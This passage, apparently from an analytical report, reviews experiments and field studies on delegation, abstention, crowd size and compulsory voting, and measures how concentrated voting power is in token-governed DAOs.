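Abstaining leaves the decision to everyone who votes, while delegating gives one chosen person's vote more weight. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared both options with a simple majority vote in which everyone takes part.

Their first experiment had 300 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom. In each round a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, and each subject received a message naming one of the colours. The screen also showed the probability that the message was right. For publicly identified experts this was always 0.7. For everyone else it was a random number between 0.5 and 0.7, which only that person could see. Groups of 5 had one expert and groups of 15 had three.

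In some rounds non-experts could vote or delegate, and in others they could vote or abstain. The computer assigned each delegated vote to an expert at random. Everyone played 40 rounds and learned after each one where the prize was and how the group had voted.

Because the competences were known, the researchers could calculate how often people ought to use each option.

| | Group of 5 | Group of 15 |
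|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Accuracy with the best use of delegation | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Accuracy with the best use of abstention | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

Letting the weakest two fifths of the non-experts vote should lower accuracy by less than two percentage points, so flooding is a minor problem in this experiment. It would matter more if the experts knew much more than everyone else. If the expert in the group of five were right with probability 0.9, accuracy would be 0.79 with everyone voting and about 0.90 with the best use of either option.

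Mooers and colleagues proved that some amount of delegation can always improve on a vote by everyone in a model like this one, as long as there are at least two non-experts and some of them may know almost nothing. Their proof starts by supposing that everyone votes:

1. Take a group with an odd number of members. A member who is barely better than a coin affects the result only when the others are tied.
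2. In a tie, the side with more of the expertise is still more likely to be right. In the group of five, the expert's side is right 61% of the time.
3. The member therefore does better to delegate to the expert than to vote. (In a group with an even number of members, one vote can also create a tie, but the conclusion is the same.)
4. When everyone has the same goal, nobody can improve on the best possible pattern of behaviour by changing only their own part in it. A vote by everyone fails this test, so some other pattern must be better.

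Abstention comes with no such guarantee. If a member of an odd-sized group is right only about half the time and abstains, the others may tie. A coin toss then settles the tie, and it is about as likely to be right as that member's vote.

The second step also shows why delegation is tempting. In a group of five where everyone else votes, anyone with a competence below 0.61 does better to delegate. But if everyone follows this rule, the expert collects too many votes. The group does best when only members with a competence below 0.543 delegate.

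### How much people delegated

Subjects delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained at about the right rate. In a group of five, an expert who is right 70% of the time should have roughly twice the weight of a typical non-expert, so one delegated vote is about enough. If two of the four non-experts delegate to the expert, the expert has three of the five votes and decides alone, so the group is right 70% of the time, which is less often than if everyone voted.

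Even non-experts with good information, whose messages were right with probability 0.65 or more, delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of 15. When the option was to abstain rather than delegate, people with equally good information abstained only 9% and 13% of the time, respectively.

The effect on accuracy is harder to establish because the rules usually produced the same decision, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data by drawing subjects at random, putting them into new groups and repeating the whole set of decisions 100,000 times. They then looked at the decisions on which two rules produced different results. Multiplying the most common gap in accuracy in those cases by how often the results differed gives a rough estimate of each option's overall effect.

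| Change in accuracy compared with everyone voting, in percentage points | Group of 5 | Group of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation, best possible | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Delegation, as people used it | about −2 | about −1 |
| Abstention, best possible | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Abstention, as people used it | about +1 | about +2 |

These estimates are uncertain, and resampling doesn't create new evidence. In groups of five, a vote by everyone beat delegation in 70% of the repetitions, but that figure is the average of 85% in one version of the experiment and 55% in another. The evidence that people delegated too much is much stronger than the evidence that this did harm.

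Subjects also mistakenly cast about 10% of their votes against their own message, mostly when the message was only slightly better than a coin flip. They may have thought that if a message had a 52% chance of being right, they should vote against it almost half the time. But a voter who wants the right answer should follow even a message that weak. Strnad assumes that voters make full use of what they know, but some subjects didn't, even though the screen showed them the exact probability that their message was right.

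### Delegation with unknown competences

Showing people the probabilities might have encouraged them to delegate. Someone who sees 55% beside their own name and 70% beside the expert's naturally compares the two numbers and may forget about the other voters. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without such numbers.

The subjects were 550 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each round, 300 moving dots appeared on the screen for one second. Most moved at random, but 3% or 5% of them drifted together to the left or right, and the subject had to say which way. After practice, each person did this 120 times. The fifth of each group with the best recent scores were the experts, and they always had to vote on the group's answer. Everyone else chose each time whether to vote or, depending on which half of the subjects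 they were in, to delegate or abstain.

On the easier version, subjects were right 59% of the time on average, with experts at 63% and the others at 58%. About 9% of the subjects got fewer than half of all 120 tasks right. Some may have been guessing, since a pure guesser is as likely to score below half as above it.

Subjects again delegated more often than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of 5 and 60% more often in groups of 15. Group accuracy rose from about 65% in groups of 5 to 90–95% in groups of 125, and groups of every size were most accurate when everyone voted. Resampling gave clearer results than in the first experiment, at least for delegation.

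| Group size | Repetitions in which everyone voting beat delegation | Repetitions in which everyone voting beat abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

Delegation still lowered accuracy only modestly. In groups of five, it changed about a quarter of the decisions. In those cases, the most likely accuracy was 46% for delegation and 54% for a vote by everyone, which lowers overall accuracy by about two percentage points. The row for 125 voters is based on only one group for each option.

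Delegation could help little here because the experts were only slightly more accurate than the other voters. A voter with a competence of 0.63 should get only about 1.6 times the weight of a voter at 0.58. In a group of five with one such expert, simple majority is already the optimal rule, and even one delegated vote gives the expert too much weight. Delegation could still have helped if the weakest members had delegated. But a subject's accuracy barely predicted whether they voted, so many delegated votes came from people who should have kept them.

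At the end, subjects estimated their own accuracy at 58% on average, very close to the truth. They overestimated the experts' accuracy, guessing 71% when it was 63%, and 70% when it was 59% on the harder version. Overrating the experts makes delegation look better than it is, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because people who held the same beliefs still delegated more than they abstained.

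A vote by everyone was the most accurate rule in the second experiment, but in the first, abstention did as well or slightly better. Mooers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a vote by everyone was the most accurate rule in both. Neither experiment gives a good reason to stop weak voters from abstaining.

### Why people delegate too much

In the first experiment, people abstained about as often as they should. This counts against one possible explanation, that abstaining feels irresponsible while delegating to an expert feels like taking part, because those feelings would probably make people abstain too little.

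Another possible explanation is that people delegate because they fear that too many ill-informed members are voting. The 61% figure shows that this fear, if correct, would be a good reason to delegate. But subjects in the first experiment learned after each round how many others had delegated, and with one exception this had no clear effect on what they did next.

Mooers and colleagues favour a simpler conjecture, that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are doing the same. With only one person and one expert, delegating would always be right, even for someone at 0.69. Deciding whether to abstain reminds people of the other voters, because abstaining leaves the decision to them. The conjecture is consistent with the many well-informed subjects who delegated. People may also fail to notice how much independent information the group loses when a few experts hold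 many of the votes.

### Delegation among people who know each other

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2025), by Berinsky, Revel and colleagues, reported more encouraging results. The researchers put general knowledge questions to groups of people who knew each other and let each person delegate to any other member. Six of the seven researchers had also co-written the 2021 paper by Halpern and colleagues, which proved that delegation is safe in large groups if it raises average competence and doesn't concentrate votes too much.

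Mooers and colleagues report that votes in these groups tended to move from less competent to more competent people, with little sign that one person would end up with too many. Both conditions for safe delegation therefore seemed plausible. But the experiment was small, and the groups didn't answer significantly more questions correctly with delegation than with a simple majority.

The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Mooers and colleagues' experiments could delegate only to one fifth of the group, so frequent delegation concentrated votes. Where people can choose anyone, and different people trust different friends, votes can spread out more. Neither team found that delegation reliably improved decisions. They differ mainly on whether delegation is dangerous, which may depend on how many people receive the votes.

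### Counting one source several times

Voters who share sources can protect the group's accuracy only if they notice the overlap and adjust for it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice and adjust for such overlap when they form their own estimates.

Subjects estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. The subject saw the first computer's estimate directly and received reports from three intermediaries. In one condition, each intermediary passed on the estimate of one of the other three computers. In the other, each intermediary reported the average of that computer's estimate and the first computer's.

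Someone who treats the averaged reports as independent estimates counts the first computer's estimate four times, once directly and three times as half of a report, so it makes up 62.5% of the final answer instead of 25%. In one round the true number was 10,000 and the four original estimates averaged 7,232. The first computer's estimate was only about 2,500, so a subject who averaged the four numbers on the screen would have answered 4,888.

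The correction is simple arithmetic. Doubling an intermediary's report and subtracting the first computer's estimate gives the other computer's estimate. But most people didn't make the correction. Enke and Zimmermann scored subjects on a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). The median score was 0.68 among the 47 subjects who received averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 who received independent ones.

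Tripling the stakes made no difference, and subjects didn't improve over ten rounds. A statistical model with two types of subjects classed 17% as close to the correct method and 83% as close to full double counting. The mistake seems to depend on how complicated the information is, since the median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task.

Enke and Zimmermann also ran an experimental asset market with 144 subjects in each condition, and trading didn't remove the error. The median score with overlapping information was 0.69. Double counting made individual traders too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it also affected the market as a whole. Individual mistakes cancel out only if they point in different directions, and people who double-count the same source all err in the same direction.

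These subjects were making estimates, not voting. In a vote, a shared source can concentrate influence even if each person interprets it correctly and nobody delegates. In Kawamura and Vlaseros's (2017) experiment, every voter receives a private signal and hears a public statement from an expert. Suppose 15 voters are each right with probability 0.6 and the expert with probability 0.7. A voter deciding alone would do better to follow the expert. But if at least eight of the 15 do, the group is right only 70% of the time, compared with 79% if they all ignore the expert and 80% if exactly two follow.

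Following the same advice creates the same problem as delegating to the expert, and it may be harder to detect, because delegation leaves a record of whose judgement is behind each vote, while 15 people who have taken the same advice appear as 15 separate voters.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In the laboratory, researchers know the right answer, can set each person's competence, and can see what the same people would have decided under another rule. This let Mooers and colleagues tell that people delegated too much. A DAO's records show how many people delegated, but researchers can't tell from them whether that was too many.

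The experiments also made delegation look better than it might elsewhere. The computer identified the experts correctly and divided the delegated votes among them at random, and every expert wanted the same result as everyone else. Token holders have to work out who is competent, and real delegates may have other interests.

The subjects also received their information for free, whereas small holders in a DAO often have little reason to study a proposal. Mooers and colleagues didn't test the effect of paying for information in their experiments, but they worked through a three-person example in which non-experts could pay to become as well informed as the expert. Delegating saved the non-experts that expense but left the group with less information and, in some cases, worse off overall.

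The stakes were also small. Subjects in the first experiment by Mooers and colleagues earned an average of $25.50 for about 90 minutes. Enke and Zimmermann tripled a payment of about ten euros, and their result suggests that a moderately larger reward wouldn't eliminate double counting. But it reveals little about decisions worth millions of dollars, for which a token holder could hire an analyst.

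The experiments are least informative about large holders. Each subject in Mooers and colleagues' experiments started with one vote and could not divide it, sell it or buy more. Experts who received delegated votes had to cast all of them, so the results don't show whether someone with 27,000 votes would choose to cast only ten.

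## Judgement records and elections: what adding people did outside the laboratory

In forecasts, quizzes and games, the right answer eventually becomes known, so researchers can score every participant and work out how well groups of any size would have done. Elections rarely have a clear right answer, but a rule change occasionally brings in many new voters at once, and researchers can see who they are and what happens to policy.

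### Choosing a football captain

The largest record comes from Fantasy Premier League, an online game in which people pick imaginary teams of real English footballers and score points when those players do well. Each week every participant, called a manager, names one player as captain and gets double points for him. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, treated these choices as votes. They took 61,635 managers who had also played in earlier seasons and calculated how many points the most popular captain in various crowds of them would have earned over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

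To find the better managers without using hindsight, they ranked everyone by how many earlier seasons each manager had played and how well each had done in them.

| Way of choosing the captain each week | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| Copy one manager at random | 212 |
| Copy one of the best 10,000 at random | 245 |
| Copy one of the best 100 at random | 277 |
| Most popular choice of 30 random managers | about 280 |
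| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Most popular choice of the best 10,000, or of any smaller number of the best | over 300 |

Adding random people helped a lot until the group reached about 30, and hardly at all after that. Adding the weaker five sixths of the managers to the best 10,000 made the choice worse, which is what flooding would look like in a real record. Of the best 10,000, 93% scored less on their own than the crowd they belonged to, so the crowd's good result didn't come from a few exceptional managers.

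The loss from adding so many people was small, though, and it rests on only 38 decisions. A striker who plays a full match, scores three goals and gets the maximum bonus earns 17 points, so a gap of 20 points could come from one or two matches. The groups covered by "any smaller number" also overlap, since the best 5,000 are all among the best 10,000, so their success doesn't amount to thousands of separate confirmations. The evidence that some managers are better than others is much stronger, because it draws on the histories of more than a million people.

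Selecting a crowd for diversity may work better than selecting it for skill. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?*, used social media to pick managers who differed from one another. These diverse crowds beat both random crowds and crowds of the top 10% or 20% by past performance.

### Estimates and economic forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) compared a whole crowd, its best member and a small crowd of two to ten members picked for their past accuracy. They used two sets of data. The first was about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures, from nearly 1,400 people in laboratory studies. The second was about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average individual's.

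| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the best latest result | 88 | 85 |
| Person with the best long-run record | 75 | 90 |
| Average of everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Average of a few with the best latest results | 66 | 74 |
| Average of a few with the best long-run records | 58 | 76 |

In both sets, averaging everyone beat following the apparent expert, because the person with the best record may not stay the most accurate. For example, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but over the next six months Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

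Small crowds again did slightly better. Three economists with good recent results had an error of 75, about 5% lower than the whole panel's 79. In the laboratory data, choosing people by their latest result was no better than averaging everyone, and choosing them by their long-run records clearly helped only when about seven people were chosen.

Even that gain may disappear when people do the selecting themselves. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to choose which of 11 economists' forecasts of a US interest rate to rely on over 24 periods. Half could pick any combination, while the rest had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11. Only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by using all 11 every time. Always following the latest top six would have done slightly better than using all 11, with an average error of 0.46 instead of 0.48, but the students who could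 pick freely usually picked too few economists and had an average error of 0.50.

These results came from averaging numbers, where one person's high guess can offset another's low one. Errors can't offset each other this way in a yes-or-no vote, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. However, votes on questions with several possible answers also improve as people join. Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, gave the 60 puzzles of a standard intelligence test to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took the most popular answer to each. One randomly chosen answer per puzzle gave about an average score. Six answers per puzzle gave a score equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the gains then shrank as groups grew to 24, the largest size tested. In a subset of 50 workers who had finished the whole test, the groups did about as well as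 their best member, without anyone having to identify that person.

### How independent are forecasters?

The figures for economists allow a rough estimate of the effective number of voters, or here of forecasters. If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, averaging *n* forecasts would divide the typical error by √*n*. Averaging the whole panel reduced it only to 0.79 of the individual error. The effective number is therefore about

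$$\frac{1}{0.79^2} \approx 1.6$$

A panel of dozens of professional economists was less accurate than two independent ones would have been. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between any two economists' errors. At that correlation, five forecasters chosen at random provide more than three quarters of the benefit of an unlimited panel. By the same calculation, the laboratory groups, which averaged about 35 people, were as accurate as 2.5 independent people. They cut the error by 37%, compared with the 83% that 35 independent people would have achieved.

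The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth and that everyone is equally good, so the second digit of the result means little. A high correlation also doesn't prove that economists copy each other. If oil prices jump after everyone has submitted a forecast, all the forecasts miss in the same direction, even if the economists worked independently. No choice of panel can remove that part of the error. Whether the correlation comes from copying or from shared surprises, adding a fiftieth economist barely improves the panel's forecast.

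### Experts who are usually right and sometimes all wrong

A typical central bank board has between five and twelve members, and a jury between six and fifteen. The psychologist Mirta Galesic and her colleagues Daniel Barkoczi and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos asked whether such small groups might be a sensible size. They use the kind of reasoning that earlier gave a best size of 23 for a mixture of helpful and misleading questions, and add an estimate of the mixture in real life. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, gives average individual accuracy in four fields, separately for easy questions, which most people get right, and for surprisingly hard ones, which most get wrong.

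These accuracies let us calculate how well groups would do if, say, 80% of questions were easy and people erred independently of one another on each question.

| Field | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | One person | Majority of seven | Majority of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election forecasts | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
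| Economic forecasts | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Seven people beat a huge crowd by three to six percentage points because they get some of the hard questions right by luck, while the crowd gets none.

The individual accuracies were recorded, but the advantage of small groups was calculated with the model. Sorting questions by how many people got them right may also exaggerate the problem, because with a small panel an ordinary question can look misleading by chance. In the fantasy football data, the scores of random crowds dipped slightly as they grew from 100 members to about 3,000, which is weak evidence of the effect in practice. The dip can't have mattered much, because random crowds of 30 and of 61,635 scored about the same.

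Galesic limits the case for moderately sized groups to decisions that everyone can agree, at least afterwards, were right or wrong, and she doesn't extend it to national votes. In an account by the Santa Fe Institute, where she works, she says that choices between candidates and policies often have no right or wrong answer, because people prefer different things.

### Elections that suddenly gained voters

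In ordinary elections, the things that raise turnout, such as a close race, also affect the result. Some countries have changed their voting rules in one region before another, so researchers can compare regions that had the new rules with regions that didn't yet.

Switzerland's 26 cantons introduced postal voting at different times. Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2015), in *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances*, found that postal voting raised turnout in federal ballots by about five percentage points. Surveys after the ballots showed that the average voter now had fewer years of education and knew less about the proposals. The cantons also spent less on welfare and taxed businesses less.

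The drop in welfare spending is surprising, since less educated citizens tend to be poorer and might be expected to vote for more of it. Hodler and colleagues explain it with a model in which the effort of voting acts as a filter:

1. Learning about politics is easier for educated people, and people who feel sure of their choice get more out of voting. When voting is a nuisance, the unsure stay at home.
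2. Postal voting removes some of the nuisance, so more unsure people vote.
3. Campaign advertising sways these voters more than the candidates' policies do, which makes campaign money more valuable.
4. Candidates raise the money by offering lobby groups favours or lower taxes, and may leave everyone else worse off, including the new voters.

Swissinfo quotes the researchers' conclusion that high participation "is not a value in itself" and that voters' knowledge is crucial.

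In Austria, by contrast, Hoffman, León and Lombardi found that compulsory voting raised turnout by roughly ten points, twice the Swiss increase, but found no change in who won or in the level or make-up of government spending. Their paper, *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, examined state and national elections from 1949 to 2010. The country's nine states changed their laws at different times and enforced fines only weakly. Compulsion had more effect on people who were uninformed, uninterested in politics and attached to no party. The researchers had seen no strong reason to expect a change in results or spending. As they explain in the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), people who vote because of a fine may want the same things as those who already vote.

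Adding voters apparently shifted vote shares in Australia, where the states adopted compulsory voting between 1914 and 1941. Before that, wealthy citizens had voted far more than working-class ones. The political scientist Anthony Fowler, summarising his study in Good Authority, reports that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. His evidence concerns the new voters' class, not what they knew.

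Parts of Switzerland have had compulsory voting, and it moved votes to the left there too. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, in *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, found that support for left-wing positions in referendums rose by up to 20 points. This is awkward for Hodler and colleagues' explanation, because in their model a fine for not voting has exactly the same effects as an easier way of voting. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, since one concerns referendum votes and the other cantonal budgets. Still, bringing in less informed voters has no single, predictable effect on policy.

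The effect on knowledge is more consistent. Hodler and colleagues cite an experiment in Peru by León (2013), in which people voted less after learning that the fine for not voting was lower, especially if they knew little about politics. They also cite De Leon and Rizzi's comparison of Brazilian students just above and below the age at which voting becomes compulsory. Having to vote raised the students' turnout but didn't noticeably make them learn more.

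### Why a change in policy isn't a mistake

In Switzerland, less informed people joined the vote and policy changed, but this shows flooding only if the new policy was a mistake. Whether lower business taxes are a mistake depends on the standard used, and a shop owner and a neighbour on welfare may disagree about them even if both understand the budget perfectly. The Australian result raises the same problem. If working-class voters wanted a Labor government and got one more often, the elections reflected people's preferences more completely, which is different from answering a question more accurately.

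To show that accuracy fell, a researcher would need a standard that existed before the vote, such as what the same voters would have chosen if they had been well informed. Hodler and colleagues' model comes close to supplying this standard, because its citizens end up with policies they would reject if they understood them. The Swiss data fit the model, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the people who found postal voting convenient preferred lower taxes.

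The Austrian result can't show that accuracy held up, either. If the old electorate was choosing badly, the larger one kept on choosing badly.

The fall in voters' knowledge is real, but it is only one part of flooding. Voters who know fewer facts about a proposal aren't necessarily more likely to vote wrongly on it, because they can follow a party or a friend with similar interests. Suppose newcomers are nonetheless less competent, voting correctly 51% of the time compared with 60% for existing voters, and that turnout rises from 40% to 45%. Newcomers then make up one voter in nine, and average competence falls from 60% to 59%. In a large electorate of independent voters, the majority is still almost certain to be right.

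### Should only the informed vote?

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that random mistakes cancel out in a large electorate but denies that voters' mistakes are random. He compared a survey of the American public with one of professional economists and argued that the public errs in the same direction on many questions, for example by underrating the benefits of markets and foreign trade. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* considers responding to such mistakes by giving more votes to people who know more, or by requiring voters to pass a test.

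Uninformed voters affect a result far more when their mistakes lean in one direction than when they are random. Suppose that a million people vote and the better option leads by 51% to 49%, or 20,000 votes. Then 125,000 people who know nothing about the options join. If each tosses a coin, they typically change the lead by about 350 votes, and the result is safe. If 58% of them vote for the worse option, they wipe out the lead.

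The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that an inclusive group brings more ways of thinking to a problem, and that this variety can matter more than individual ability. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann rely more on group size in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), arguing that a large electorate whose voters are only slightly better than chance can outdo a small, well-informed elite. Variety also has mathematical support. According to Braha and de Aguiar's review, Ladha showed that when groups of voters tend to make opposite mistakes, a majority can become more accurate even if some of the voters know little.

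Caplan is right that people share errors. The economists' effective number of 1.6 and the surprisingly hard questions in Galesic's four fields both suggest this, as does research on sports betting. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues studied how crowds predict results against the bookmakers' points spread. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), bettors' predictions are biased, and the crowd did badly.

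But many of these people were experts. If a test had admitted only economists to the vote, their errors would still have been heavily correlated. Shared error is a reason to restrict the vote only if informed voters share less of it, or are better enough in other ways to compensate. The measured gains from selection are modest, at about 5% less error among economists and perhaps 7% more points in fantasy football. Caplan's comparison also treats economists' views as the correct answers, which is reasonable for a question about the effects of a tariff but less reasonable for whether the country should have one.

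The election studies address the narrower question of whether the next voters to join would shift the result. In Austria they didn't, which counts against the fear that a surge of uninformed voters will swing elections. But this doesn't count against Caplan's main charge, because adding people who share the existing voters' errors wouldn't shift the result either.

The records support Landemore and Goodin and Spiekermann more strongly when the alternative to a group is one apparent expert. Groups beat the expert in both of Mannes and colleagues' data sets, and Bhatt and colleagues' diverse crowds even beat crowds of proven performers. Discussion can also help. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2018) reports that a large crowd became more accurate when it was split into small, separate groups that talked things over. However, none of these results required including everyone.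 Thirty random football managers did as well as 61,635, and the diverse crowds were deliberately chosen samples. These findings support including many kinds of people more than including every person, so the case for universal suffrage has to rest largely on people's right to a say.

A government that wanted to select its voters would also lack the track records that made selection work in these studies. Goldstein and colleagues could rank football managers because the game had scored every one of them for years. Nobody scores voters on whether they were right, so the government would have to test general knowledge and hope that people who knew more also had better judgement.

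## Voting records: how concentrated power is in token-governed organisations

Nobody scores a DAO's members on their judgement, but researchers can measure how few people hold most of the voting power. Blockchains publicly record the tokens in every wallet, and usually the delegations and votes too. The published figures vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Three measures and a DAO of five voters

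Suppose a DAO has five voters, Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, who have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 votes. Researchers mostly use three measures of concentration:

- The *Nakamoto coefficient* is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the votes. Ana and Ben have 70 between them, so here it is 2.
- The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. Here it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.285. It would be 0.2 if the five had equal votes and 1 if one of them had all the votes.
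- The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same number of votes and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has them all.

If *s*₁ is the smallest share, *s*₂ the next smallest and so on up to *s*ₙ, the Gini coefficient is

$$G=\frac{2\,(1s_1+2s_2+\dots+ns_n)}{n}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

For the five voters this gives 1.56 − 1.2 = 0.36.

If voters are independent and equally competent, as the basic jury theorem assumes, the variance of the weighted share of correct votes is *p*(1 − *p*) times the HHI. The effective number of voters is therefore 1/HHI, or about 3.5 for this DAO.

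The Gini coefficient is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how many holders have almost nothing. If 95 empty wallets join the DAO, its Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.97, while the other two measures stay the same. A DAO with thousands of tiny holders has a Gini coefficient close to 1 whether two people or twenty decide its votes.

All three measures can also understate concentration. If Ana spreads her 40 votes evenly over four wallets, the HHI falls to 0.165 and the Gini coefficient to 0.25, while the Nakamoto coefficient rises to 3, although Ana has as much power as before.

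Definitions of the Nakamoto coefficient also vary. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026), which examines blockchains whose operators get their influence from staked tokens, counts the accounts needed to control a third of the stake rather than half. The toy DAO's coefficient is 1 under this definition.

### How much the largest delegates hold

The broadest recent measurement covers the 54 DAOs whose turnout Madhwal and colleagues measured in October 2026. They started with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and removed test projects, duplicates, organisations with no proposals and those whose tokens they couldn't match to market data. They had delegate data for 52 of the 54.

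| Share of delegated votes | Median DAO | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate | 41.6% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Five largest | 88.7% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Ten largest | 97.8% | 39.3% | 100% |

The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2 and the highest was 15. The median HHI was 0.252, which corresponds to about four independent voters of equal weight. If the delegates' judgements have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number falls to about three.

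These electorates are very small by the standards of the jury theorems. Suppose every delegated vote is cast and a delegate with 41.6% of the votes is wrong. Even if the remaining votes were spread among a great many independent people, each would have to be right more than about 86% of the time to overrule that delegate reliably.

A "delegate" in these figures can also be a large holder. In DAOs such as Uniswap, holders must delegate to themselves before they can vote with their own tokens. In the data from *Fairness in Token Delegation*, 92% of Uniswap's delegations up to June 2025 went from a wallet to itself. The delegated total therefore includes both votes entrusted to others and votes that owners kept.

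Madhwal and colleagues also compared the largest delegates with each DAO's quorum. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could make the calculation, the largest delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone, but could still lose if others voted against the proposal. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all delegated votes combined, so no vote could be valid until more holders delegated.

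Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year, so some of the concentration may come from abandoned projects. But the quorum result was nearly the same among the active DAOs, at 14 out of 23. The sample also leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, a popular platform that counts votes outside the blockchain.

The concentration of power also varies with a DAO's purpose. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, chose 100 DAOs from a list of 2,391 to cover different purposes, treasury sizes and voting systems. Social and public-interest DAOs had lower Gini coefficients than those that invest money or run blockchain infrastructure.

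### Tokens held, votes delegated and votes cast

Power in a DAO can look more or less concentrated depending on whether one counts its tokens, the votes people have activated or the votes they cast. These measures differ considerably for the lending service Compound.

| What is counted in Compound | Smallest number who make up more than half |
|---|---|
| Tokens in wallets, June 2025 | 19 wallets |
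| Delegated votes, June 2025 | 13 delegates |
| Votes cast on an average proposal, in earlier research | 3 voters |

The first two figures come from *Fairness in Token Delegation*, and Pahari and colleagues cite the third. Power becomes more concentrated at each step because many holders never delegate and many delegates don't vote.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* measured Gini coefficients in five DAOs. For tokens held, the coefficient was above 0.99 in Compound, Uniswap, the lending service Aave and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for wallets. It was 0.75 in Nouns, whose tokens are artworks sold at auction. For voting power, it was above 0.94 in all five. Small wallets easily raise the Gini coefficient, so these numbers are less alarming than they seem. The differences between the DAOs are more informative. A single delegate held half of the delegated votes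 in ENS, while it took 16 delegates to exceed half in Uniswap.

The paper concludes that delegation amplifies the inequality in token holdings. Its figures for Uniswap suggest the opposite, because eight or fewer wallets held half of the tokens. But that comparison isn't quite fair, since the largest wallets may not belong to voters.

Born, Gati and other economists at the European Central Bank tried to identify the wallets' owners in *Who to regulate?*, a working paper published in 2026. They examined Uniswap, Aave, the lending service MakerDAO and the digital currency project Ampleforth, using data from late 2022 and May 2023. In each, the 100 largest wallets held more than 80% of the tokens. In October 2022, addresses linked to Uniswap itself held 43% of its tokens. Exchanges held 22% of Aave's tokens.

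Counting treasuries and exchanges as large holders exaggerates concentration, because treasuries shouldn't vote and exchanges mostly hold tokens for customers. But Born and colleagues couldn't separate an exchange's own tokens from its customers', or a project's treasury from its founders' holdings, so excluding all these wallets could also exclude some real large holders.

The total used to calculate voters' share matters just as much. For Ampleforth, Born and colleagues report that 20 leading voters held 96% of the delegated votes, equal to only 4.8% of the tokens in circulation, because holders had delegated just 5% of those tokens. The 20 voters would win if nobody else took part, but the other holders could easily outvote them by taking part.

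Born and colleagues also searched forums, social media and code repositories for the identities of the 68 leading voters, ranked by participation. Most were delegates. The researchers could not identify 37% of the 68. Another 21% were private individuals, 19% were blockchain companies, 12% were student blockchain societies and 7% were venture capital or hedge funds. By May 2023, the unidentified share of a slightly smaller group had risen to 46%. These are percentages of voters, not votes, so they don't show that individuals have more power than funds. Uniswap's top voter on both dates was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

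### How registration and staking concentrate votes

Pahari and colleagues argue that some concentration of power comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. They read the software of 48 DAOs with large treasuries and combined it with blockchain data from 1 September 2025.

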